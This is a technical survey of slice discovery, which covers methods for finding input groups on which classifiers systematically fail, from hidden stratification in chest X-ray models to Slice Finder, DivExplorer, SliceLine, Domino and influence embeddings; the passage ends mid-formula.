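# Slice discovery: automatic methods for finding systematic errors in classifiers, and what their record implies for language models

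## Why a classifier with high average accuracy can fail on whole groups of inputs

Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a trained machine-learning model does badly, when nobody has marked those groups beforehand. Researchers developed most of the methods between 2019 and 2023, chiefly for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train a classifier on examples paired with the correct answer, called the label, then measure its accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples they kept out of training. This accuracy is an average, so it can be high even when the classifier fails on an entire kind of input.

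The best-known case is a chest X-ray classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined this classifier, whose data came from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. Overall, it did about as well as the published state of the art, with an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist then read through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, the classifier's AUC could be measured separately for each group. It was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with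 a drain and 0.77 on those without.

The classifier did worse on the more urgent cases. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a patient with a drain is already being treated. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the average mostly reflected performance on the easier, less urgent cases.

The problem persists in newer models. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on small collapsed lungs. With only a simple final layer trained on top, the best model caught 96.7% of the cases with a chest tube, but all eight did no better than guessing on cases without one. Retraining the whole network helped somewhat, raising two of the better models to 72% and 59%. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*,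 compared six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five did better on images with chest tubes. The sixth did not, but it was near chance at finding collapsed lungs on another dataset.

The size of the effect varies. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a classification layer on one of those six models and found a gap of only 0.028 (0.840 against 0.812). However, their drain labels for healthy lungs came from another classifier. When they checked five images by eye, three marked "no drain" had one.

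### How an average hides a group

Suppose a classifier is tested on 10,000 held-out images, 300 of which (3%) belong to some group, and it gets half of that group and 2% of the other images wrong. That makes 150 errors inside the group and 194 outside it, for an overall accuracy of 96.6%. If the classifier had done as well on the group as on the rest, accuracy would have been 98%, so the group's higher error rate lowers overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Even if the classifier got every image in the group wrong, overall accuracy would still be 95.1%.

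This sum requires knowing which 300 images belong to the group, and usually nobody does. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic, and most slices that might matter have no label. CXR14 has labels for 14 diseases but none for drains, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) needed a separately trained drain detector for its experiment on this shortcut. CheXpert, another widely used chest X-ray collection, also lacks drain labels, according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

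Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general phenomenon hidden stratification. It occurs when the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect a model's training, its performance and patient outcomes. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, and both central and peripheral ones. If a test set has only the coarse label, evaluators cannot tell from it that a model misses one kind.

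To collect the right annotations, a developer would have to anticipate every relevant type of systematic error, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that a list of subclasses goes out of date, for instance when a new treatment leaves a new kind of object in the picture. Reading the errors by hand, as the radiologist did, needs no list, but it depends on one person noticing a pattern and works worst for rare groups.

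So they also tried k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the vectors of similar images lie close together. They ran k-means on the embeddings of the collapsed-lung images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, although the algorithm had been given no information about drains. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated images with metal hardware from those without it. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

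### The problem stated formally

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the task the formal statement that much later work builds on. Write $X$ for an input, $Y$ for its label and $h$ for the trained classifier. Assume that the data contain $k$ slices, which may overlap, and let $S^{(j)}$ be 1 if an input belongs to slice $j$ and 0 if it does not. The classifier underperforms on slice $j$ if

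$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0\big]-\epsilon .$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, so higher is better. Average performance inside the slice must be lower than average performance outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$, which depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments. The invented group above meets this condition because its accuracy is 50%, compared with 98% outside it, a gap of 48 points.

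A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a labelled dataset. It does not receive the $S^{(j)}$. It returns a set of slicing functions $\psi$, each of which takes an input together with its label and answers 1 (in the group) or 0 (out of it). The label matters here, because "collapsed lung without a drain" and "healthy lung without a drain" are different slices, and the classifier may fail on only one of them. The method succeeds if for every true slice $u$ it has returned some function $v$ with

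$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta ,$$

that is, if more than a fraction $\beta$ of the returned group really belongs to the slice.

This standard is fairly lenient. It requires precision but not coverage, so a function that picks out only ten of several hundred untreated collapsed lungs meets it. A method also meets it if it returns the right group along with fifty meaningless ones. Plumb and colleagues therefore also measure how much of each true slice a method covers and how many of its groups match no true slice.

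The formulas rest on two requirements. The classifier must have a high error rate on the group, and the group must be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person can recognise. Only the first requirement has an equation. Coherence is assumed, since the true slices are supposed to be ones a domain expert would find familiar.

A high error rate and coherence are each trivial to achieve without the other. The set of all inputs that the classifier got wrong has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common. A familiar category such as "X-rays of patients over sixty" is coherent, but the classifier may have no trouble with it.

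A group of inputs can be coherent and have a high error rate, yet still mislead the user. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, that group is perfectly coherent and has a 100% error rate, and the user may conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. The error rate should be measured over all inputs that fit the concept, including those the method left out.

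Recent work has tightened the definition. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares examples that have an attribute with examples of the same class that lack it, so that the attribute is not blamed for errors that arise because the class is hard. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that slice discovery should identify the cause of the failure as well as the group, because a description produced by another model may have little to do with why the classifier went wrong.

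### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed documented classifier failures and identified three causes, which were rare subgroups, spurious correlations and noisy labels. They later recreated all three artificially to test slice discovery methods.

**Rare subgroups.** Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) constructs a family of datasets in which an ordinarily trained linear model's accuracy on its worst group falls in proportion to the rare group's share $\alpha$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero. A model trained to reduce error on its worst group approaches perfect accuracy on the same data.

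Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 81 of the 643 cases. Rarity alone cannot explain this gap, because the detector caught 95.7% of a rarer type, with 29 cases. Some groups are also harder to classify, and the detector did worst on visually subtle fractures, catching 90.0%. Sohoni and colleagues treat such inherent hardness as a separate cause of errors that rebalancing the data cannot remove.

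**Spurious correlations.** A spurious correlation is an association between the label and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but not in general. One example is the association between collapsed lungs and the chest drains used to treat them. Another involves the violet ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that melanoma classifiers had come to depend on the ink and so did worse on lesions without it. Such a correlation tends to produce two failing slices with opposite errors. A classifier that relies on chest drains misses collapsed lungs without a drain and raises false alarms on healthy lungs with one.

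**Noisy labels.** Sometimes the labels are less accurate for one group than for the rest. MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, labels each case only as normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reviewed cases found that 92% of the fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. A classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. Degenerative disease also has subtle visual signs, which may explain part of the gap. If the test labels have the same problem, some of the classifier's apparent errors will be correct predictions.

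Whether a failing slice matters depends on how the classifier is used, whatever caused the failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the MURA result clinically unimportant because degenerative disease is rarely a surprise or an emergency. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a companion piece to *Domino*, describes a stock image classifier that had trouble recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. A self-driving car company might be able to ignore the errors on interior photographs, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would need the classifier to recognise racing cars.

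### Groups named in advance

Slice discovery differs from the older practice of choosing groups first and then measuring the model on each. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the classic example of the older practice. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that commercial software for classifying faces as male or female worked unevenly across skin types. Existing benchmarks could not settle this, because about 80% or more of the faces in the ones they checked were lighter-skinned. They therefore built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a standard six-point scale.

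"Gender Shades" tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found overall error rates between 6.3% and 12.1%. The rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's classifier was wrong on 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but on 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Breaking down the errors by gender or skin tone alone would not have isolated this group.

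In an audit of this kind, each group is coherent because the testers define it in words before they measure anything. They also count every member of the group, not just the failures, so they don't mistake a common group for an error-prone one. But somebody has to think of the group and pay for the labels. Medical imaging still relies mostly on this approach, using whatever attributes the hospital recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that such checks miss failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs don't contain.

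## Searching for failing groups by recorded attributes

The pneumothorax classifier's weakness stayed hidden because nobody had recorded which patients had drains. Many datasets do record attributes of this kind. A hospital database may hold each patient's age, sex and ward, and a bank's file on loan applicants consists almost entirely of such attributes. A program can then measure the model's errors on every combination of them.

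A slice here is a conjunction, a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "age over 60 and hospital B". These conditions describe the slice, so a slice with few of them is almost always coherent. The audit by Buolamwini and Gebru also used groups defined by attributes, but here a program, rather than the tester, chooses which attributes to combine.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each example has 20 yes/no attributes, there are 40 single conditions, 760 conjunctions of two conditions (190 pairs of attributes with four settings each), and 9,120 conjunctions of three (1,140 triples with eight settings each). That makes 9,920 candidate groups, and almost 3.5 billion if conjunctions can be any length. A method therefore needs a way to skip most of them and to distinguish real failures from chance.

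### From broad groups to narrow ones

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which compares the model's loss on a slice with its loss on all the other examples. (Loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse.) It scores the difference by its effect size:

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S,h)-\psi(S',h)}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

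Here $S$ is the slice, $S'$ is the rest of the data, $h$ is the model, $\psi$ is the average loss, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the individual losses in $S$. An effect size of 1 means the two average losses differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

A slice must also pass Welch's t-test, which asks whether there are enough examples to show that the difference is real:

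$$t=\frac{\psi(S,h)-\psi(S',h)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}+\dfrac{\sigma_{S'}^2}{|S'|}}}$$

The symbol $|S|$ stands for the number of examples in the slice.

Slice Finder starts with groups defined by a single condition. It goes through them from largest to smallest, reporting those that pass both tests and adding another condition to each one that fails. It never subdivides a slice it has reported, since any part of that slice would be smaller and take longer to describe. It stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

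Chung and colleagues tried this on census records of 30,000 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The top result was people married to a civilian spouse, a group of 14,065 with an effect size of 0.58. They also tried growing a decision tree around the errors, which splits the data into parts that do not overlap and so can miss one of two overlapping slices. Two of the tree's top five census slices contained only five and seven people. When Chung and colleagues planted failures by flipping labels in randomly chosen slices, the search over conjunctions recovered those slices more accurately than the tree did, and k-means clustering did much worse than either.

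### Groups that fail only in combination

Slice Finder can miss the real failure because it stops at the first bad slices it finds. In *Looking for Trouble* (2021), Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis showed this with artificial data containing ten yes/no attributes. They made the classifier wrong on half of the examples in which the first three attributes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, had the same value, and right on all others. The error rate is then 50% where $a=b=c=1$ and 25% where $a=b=1$. Where $a=1$ it is 12.5%, the same as the overall rate, so no single attribute looks suspicious. Slice Finder found all six pairs bad enough to report and stopped there. It reached the two triples only after Pastor and colleagues raised its effect-size threshold to 1.65, which a user who did not already know the answer would have had no reason to do.

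Their own tool, DivExplorer, examines every slice above a minimum size. It scores a slice $I$ by its divergence,

$$\Delta_f(I)=f(I)-f(D),$$

where $D$ is the whole dataset and $f$ is a rate such as the false-positive rate. They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among 6,172 defendants, COMPAS wrongly labelled 8.8% of those who did not reoffend as high risk. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 30.8%, a divergence of 0.22.

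DivExplorer can search exhaustively because it uses frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms for finding items that often occur together, such as products in a shopping basket. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so when a slice falls below the minimum size, the algorithm can skip every longer conjunction that includes the same conditions. DivExplorer counts right and wrong predictions while the mining algorithm counts group sizes, which adds less than 7% to the running time. With the minimum size set at 1% of the data, it took under 20 seconds on five of six datasets. Pastor and colleagues state as a theorem that the output contains every slice above the minimum size, with its correct divergence. Yingjun Wu, who checked the paper for the database conference SIGMOD, reproduced its results with their help.

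Adding conditions to a group never makes it larger, but can raise or lower its error rate. In the COMPAS data, the false-positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 points above average, but for those with no prior offences it was only 0.9 points above. A search that stopped at the broader group would miss this difference. DivExplorer also uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide a slice's divergence among its conditions. For each condition, it averages how much adding that condition changes the divergence, over every order in which the conditions could be added. In the group with the 30.8% rate, having more than three prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

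A complete search returns a very long list. On census data, DivExplorer returned 4,534 slices for false positives alone, many of them near-duplicates. Only 40 remained after dropping every slice that could lose a condition without its divergence changing by more than 0.05. *Divisi* (2025) addresses the problem with an interactive tool that lets data scientists re-rank slices and see how they overlap, but its search is approximate.

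Pastor and colleagues also tested whether DivExplorer's output helped people. They trained a network on COMPAS data in which they had labelled everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender, then asked 35 computer science students which groups the errors affected most. Of the students given DivExplorer's output, 89% named the planted group in full or in part, compared with 20% of those who saw only sample predictions. Most students given Slice Finder's output named only the age or the charge, because Slice Finder had reported the two separately and not in combination. Only about nine students saw each type of output, so the percentages are imprecise.

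### Skipping groups that cannot score well

A user who wants only the few worst slices does not need the full list. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, gave a method that finds the $K$ worst exactly, according to this score:

$$sc(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ is the average error overall, and $n$ is the number of examples. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small size. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The whole dataset scores zero, so only slices with positive scores are of interest.

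The score itself can rise or fall as conditions are added, so it cannot be used directly to discard anything. But a slice contains no more examples, and no more total error, than any broader slice it lies within. SliceLine uses this to calculate the highest score that a slice, or anything narrower, could reach:

$$\max_{m\,\le\, s\,\le\, u}\;\alpha\left(\frac{n}{s}\cdot\frac{b(s)}{E}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{s}-1\right)$$

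Here $s$ is the unknown size of the slice, $m$ is the minimum size, $u$ is the size of the smallest broader slice, $E$ is the total error in the dataset, and $b(s)$ is the most error the slice could contain. When each prediction is scored as right or wrong, $b(s)$ is the smaller of $s$ and the lowest error count among the broader slices. If the bound is zero or less, or no higher than the $K$-th best score so far, SliceLine drops the slice and every slice inside it.

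Suppose the 20 yes/no attributes above describe 10,000 examples, of which the model gets 500 wrong. The minimum size is 100, which is SliceLine's default of 1%, and $\alpha$ is 0.95, the value in most of its experiments. Suppose also that eight of the attributes are "yes" for fewer than 100 examples each. Those eight "yes" conditions fail the minimum size, and so does every conjunction that includes one. This alone cuts the 9,920 candidates to 5,116.

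If a condition covers only 31 of the 500 errors, the best possible slice inside it has 100 examples, including all 31 errors. Its error rate of 31% is 6.2 times the average, so the first term of its score is 0.95 × 5.2 = 4.94. The size penalty is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. The score cannot exceed −0.01, so SliceLine can discard the condition and everything built on it. If four of the twelve remaining attributes each have one such value, 3,466 candidates are left.

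The minimum score for the top $K$ rises as SliceLine finds higher-scoring slices. A slice of 300 examples with 90 errors scores 3.13, while no slice within a condition with 40 errors can score above 1.70. Once SliceLine has found $K$ slices that score above 1.70, it can drop that condition too.

Sagadeeva and Boehm made the remaining work fast by turning it into matrix multiplication. One matrix has a row for each example and a column for each condition, with a 1 wherever the example meets the condition. A second has the same columns and a row for each candidate slice, with a 1 for each condition that defines the slice. Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives the number of each slice's conditions that each example meets, and an example belongs to a slice of $L$ conditions if that number is $L$. Adding up the examples in each slice gives its size, and weighting them by their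 errors gives its total error, for all slices at once. On a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows and about 76 million possible conditions, only 209 conditions met the minimum size. The search covered combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

In practice, however, the search may be exact only up to a set number of conditions. On two other datasets, some attributes were so closely correlated that even combinations of many conditions matched large groups, and on a third, thousands of single conditions met the minimum size. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit all three searches to combinations of at most three or four conditions, so they would have missed any failing group that took five to define.

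More recent work has mostly made the search faster to repeat. In 2025, Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm reused the results of an earlier search after the data and model had changed (*Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*). When they added twelve rows, the new search was 1.7 times faster on census data and about four times faster on two larger datasets, while still guaranteeing exact results. An optional shortcut made the search up to 34 times faster. It returned the same worst slices in all their experiments, but they cannot guarantee that it always will.

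### Groups that fail by chance

Even a model that fails equally often everywhere will look bad on some slices by chance. Testing 9,920 slices of such a model at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 496 false alarms. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests carry a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

Slice Finder limits false findings across its many tests with a procedure called $\alpha$-investing. The procedure starts with a budget of allowable error, draws on it for each test, and adds to it whenever a test is significant. It is meant to keep $\mathbb{E}(V)/\mathbb{E}(R)$ at or below a chosen level, where $V$ is the number of false findings and $R$ the number of all findings. It works without knowing the number of tests in advance, unlike the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by that number. Slice Finder uses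 its whole budget on each test. This assumes that the large slices it tests first are likely to be real. If they aren't, a failed test can leave little of the budget for later tests.

DivExplorer computes a t-value for each slice but does not correct for the number of slices it examines. A Bonferroni correction for 4,534 slices would require a t-value of about 4.4. The top census results, at around 25, are well above this threshold, as is the COMPAS group with the 30.8% rate, at 7.1. The finding that having no prior offences brings the rate for African-American men close to average has a t-value of only 2.8. Chance alone produces a value that large about once in 200 comparisons, so this finding needs to be checked on new data.

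Sagadeeva and Boehm apply no correction either. They argue that a large minimum size, a short list and a person inspecting the results make false discoveries unlikely. The worked example supports this for small slices, since a slice of 100 would need 32 errors for a positive score and chance predicts five. The support is weaker for large slices. A slice covering half the data needs 264 errors when chance predicts 250, and it would have that many by chance about 11% of the time. Such a slice would rank low, but a positive score is weak evidence of a problem. The risk is greater still with small datasets. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) report in *Measurement Under Selection* that SliceLine found high-error groups in a language model's answers to two small benchmark samples, where their stricter check confirmed none.

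### What the attributes leave out

Even a complete search covers only the conditions recorded in the table. If no column records chest drains, none of these methods can return "collapsed lung without a drain". At best they will return an attribute correlated with drains, such as a particular ward, which the user may mistake for the cause.

Numeric attributes such as age cause a milder version of the same problem, because the methods first have to divide them into ranges. Pastor and colleagues show that using finer ranges never hides a divergence, since the divergence of a wide range is a weighted average of the divergences of its parts. But finer ranges hold fewer examples and may fall below the minimum size.

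Some groups can't be described by a short list of ranges. In *Mining the Minoria*, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024) give the invented example of a basketball dataset that records height and salary but not sex. Their method looks for weighted combinations of the numeric features along which most examples cluster and a few form a long tail, then checks whether the model does badly in the tail. In the example, the tail consists mostly of female athletes. The method finds groups that conjunctions would miss, but it doesn't provide a ready-made description of them, so an expert has to look at the examples and work out who they are.

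Photographs and free text usually come with few or no useful attributes, so some methods add them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) runs SliceLine on images described by attributes such as gender and how much of the person is hidden from view. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) have a language model label each example by any criterion the user writes. In both cases, someone or something has to name the attribute before the search can use it.

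## Choosing the representation in which errors are grouped

Most slice discovery methods for images turn each input into an embedding, then look for regions of the embedding space where the classifier makes many mistakes. This removes the need for anyone to name an attribute to search by. These methods assume that nearby images share something a person would recognise.

The choice of embedding limits every later step. A method usually has only each example's embedding, its label and the classifier's prediction. Suppose images of collapsed lungs with and without drains had the same embeddings. The method could still use labels and predictions to separate the missed cases from the detected ones, but it would return all the missed cases as one group, because nothing in its input would show which had drains. Something similar may explain the poor k-means result on bone X-rays.

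Even a good embedding does not guarantee coherent clusters. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* points out that it is often unclear which concept defines a cluster, so developers don't know what new data to collect to fix the weakness.

### The classifier's own activations

The classifier is one source of embeddings. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. Slice discovery methods usually use the activations of the second-to-last layer, from which the network computes its final scores. Spotlight (D'Eon and colleagues, 2021) and PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues) both do this.

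Sohoni and colleagues argued for grouping examples by the classifier's own activations. No clustering algorithm can separate two subclasses whose activations have identical distributions, but the classifier must do equally well on both, because its prediction depends only on the activations. If it does worse on one subclass, the distributions must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more they must differ.

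The argument guarantees some separation but not a clean cluster. Suppose a group makes up 6% of a class, and the classifier misclassifies 60% of the group and 15% of the rest. Errors inside the group then make up 3.6% of the class and errors outside it 14.1%, so only about a fifth of the errors belong to the group. If the activations differ only in how far examples fall on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, clustering the errors won't produce a cluster in which the group's share is much higher.

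Sohoni and colleagues ran into this problem with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Their classifier for blond hair was 95.7% accurate overall but 40.3% accurate on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. When their method, George, clustered the classifier's activations, one cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of its members were blond men. Sohoni and colleagues then replaced the activations with features from BiT, a large image model pretrained for general use. The best cluster now contained 68% of the blond men, and 93% of its members were blond men. But on the other three datasets, George produced better final classifiers with the original activations than with BiT.

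### Features from other models

An external model such as BiT can preserve details that the classifier discards because its task does not require them. But the external model's representation contains no information about how the classifier reaches its answers, so the method must get that information from the classifier's predictions.

Singla and colleagues' Barlow (2021) uses an adversarially robust model, a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to an image that would fool an ordinary network. Individual features of such networks tend to correspond to visible patterns, which makes rules built on them easier to interpret. Barlow found the fewest planted slices in tests by Plumb and colleagues, but they attribute this to its decision tree, so the result is weak evidence about robust features themselves.

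Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino around CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Training moves the vectors of matching images and texts closer together, so an image's vector tends to preserve the kinds of things captions mention. Because images and phrases share one space, Domino can also look for a phrase that describes a slice. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works even on a model available only through an online interface.

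CLIP probably represents specialised images such as X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained similar models on medical data, including one on 89,651 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and one on 6,254 recordings of brain activity (EEGs) with neurologists' reports. This works only if the text mentions the features that matter. For example, a model trained on reports that never mentioned drains would be unlikely to learn to represent drains.

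Another problem, according to *HiBug2* (2025), is that embedding spaces like CLIP's are entangled, meaning they mix many attributes together. Clusters may then group photographs by main subject when the failure depends on lighting. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that embeddings learned from web data may carry social biases, and ask whether a method that uses them is less likely to find failures on underrepresented groups.

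### Which representation finds more planted slices

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings by running the same Domino clustering step on each one. They scored each discovered slice by precision-at-10, the share of its ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice.

Some of the classifiers were simulated by drawing predictions at random, with a lower chance of a correct answer inside the planted slice, so there was probably no other coherent slice to find. On natural images, CLIP embeddings achieved a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570 with these simulated classifiers, 9 percentage points higher than BiT and 23 higher than a network with random weights. A simulated classifier has no activations, so this test could not include activations as a representation.

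With classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues had actually trained, CLIP did no better than BiT. Both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points.

On natural images, the evidence for learning from text comes from simulated failures. The medical results are more favourable but harder to interpret. With simulated classifiers on chest X-rays, an embedding learned from X-rays and reports scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. But BiT learned from ordinary photographs, so the advantage may come from training on X-rays rather than the text. On EEGs, an embedding learned with reports scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for the activations of a seizure classifier, but that comparison used only 30 test cases and the confidence intervals just overlap.

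The classifier's activations did much better on correlation slices, where the classifier relies on an incidental feature, and the gap with CLIP was much smaller there. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that relies on a feature probably represents it in its activations. A classifier that uses drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, has to represent drains. But a classifier that misses a rare kind of bird because it saw few examples may never have learned what distinguishes that bird. Of the 984 natural-image tests with trained classifiers, 520 involved correlation slices, so if each test counted equally, the gap on the other two kinds of slice must have been well over 15 points.

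Plumb and colleagues got a better result with the classifier's own activations. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, uses computer-drawn images of shapes, and the classifier must detect whether a square is present. Each planted slice is defined by several features, such as a striped texture or the presence of a circle. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's activations, were less sensitive to which features defined the slice than Barlow and Domino, which use external models.

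Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's activations in place of CLIP embeddings. Domino's discovery rate, the share of planted slices that its output covers, rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Its false discovery rate, the share of returned groups that match no planted slice, fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The researchers suggest that CLIP suits photographs better than drawings because it was trained on images from the web.

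How the two benchmarks plant slices probably matters too. SpotCheck gives the wrong label to every training image in a planted slice, and the resulting classifiers are almost always wrong inside the slice and right outside it. A classifier has to recognise the slice to reproduce those wrong labels, so its activations should represent the slice well. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted rare slices by removing most of the examples and noisy slices by corrupting at most 30% of the labels, neither of which requires the classifier to recognise the slice.

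A user who suspects a spurious correlation therefore has good reason to start with the classifier's activations, and one who suspects a rare subgroup has reason to try an external model. When the cause is unknown, it makes sense to try both. Some newer methods combine the two. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER projects the classifier's own image features into a space shared with text.

All four methods in SpotCheck were less likely to find a slice defined by position, such as squares in the upper half of the image. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that object detection, where a model must locate each object, requires reasoning about individual objects and how they are arranged. *VISLIX* (2025) addresses part of this problem by embedding each detected object together with its surroundings, so that one vector does not have to represent the whole image.

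### Grouping errors by their causes in the training data

All of these representations group inputs that some network encodes similarly. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, which instead groups errors by their cause. Under its definition, a slice is coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same set of training examples pushed the classifier towards them.

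InfEmbed starts from influence functions, which estimate how a test example's loss would change if one training example were removed and the model retrained. For a training example $z'$ and a test example $z$, the influence is

$$I(z',z)=\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how the loss curves. Up to a constant, $H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z')$ is the shift in the parameters from removing $z'$. Multiplying it by the test example's gradient gives the change in the test loss. If this value is positive, removing $z'$ would raise the loss, so $z'$ was helpful, and if it is negative, $z'$ was harmful.

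The list $E(z)$ contains the influence of each training example on $z$. Two test examples count as having the same cause if their lists are similar. Clustering the lists directly would take a lot of computation, since each has as many entries as there are training examples.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute in full. For the 8.9 million parameters that Wang and colleagues used in their largest image study, it would have about 79 trillion entries. They use a shortcut developed by Schioppa and colleagues in 2022, which needs only the product of the Hessian with a series of vectors. A few hundred such products (500 in most of the experiments) yield a small matrix that captures the directions of greatest curvature. Keeping the top $D$ directions, usually 100, gives the approximation

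$$H_\theta^{-1}\approx M\lambda^{-1}M^{\top},$$

where the columns of $M$ are those directions and the diagonal matrix $\lambda$ holds the curvature along each. The approximation splits neatly into two halves, so each example can have its own short vector:

$$\mu(z)=\lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta).$$

This is the influence embedding. The dot product $\mu(z')^{\top}\mu(z)$ is the approximate influence of $z'$ on $z$. It follows that test examples with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences:

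$$\lVert E(z_i)-E(z_j)\rVert^2=\sum_n\Big(\mu(z'_n)^{\top}\big(\mu(z_i)-\mu(z_j)\big)\Big)^2\le C\,\lVert\mu(z_i)-\mu(z_j)\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is over the training examples, and $C=\sum_n\lVert\mu(z'_n)\rVert^2$ is the same for every pair of test examples. InfEmbed runs k-means on the influence embeddings. The guarantee holds in only one direction, since two examples with similar lists can still have embeddings that are far apart.

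A simplified case shows what InfEmbed groups together. If one uses only the last layer and ignores the Hessian, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x' ,$$

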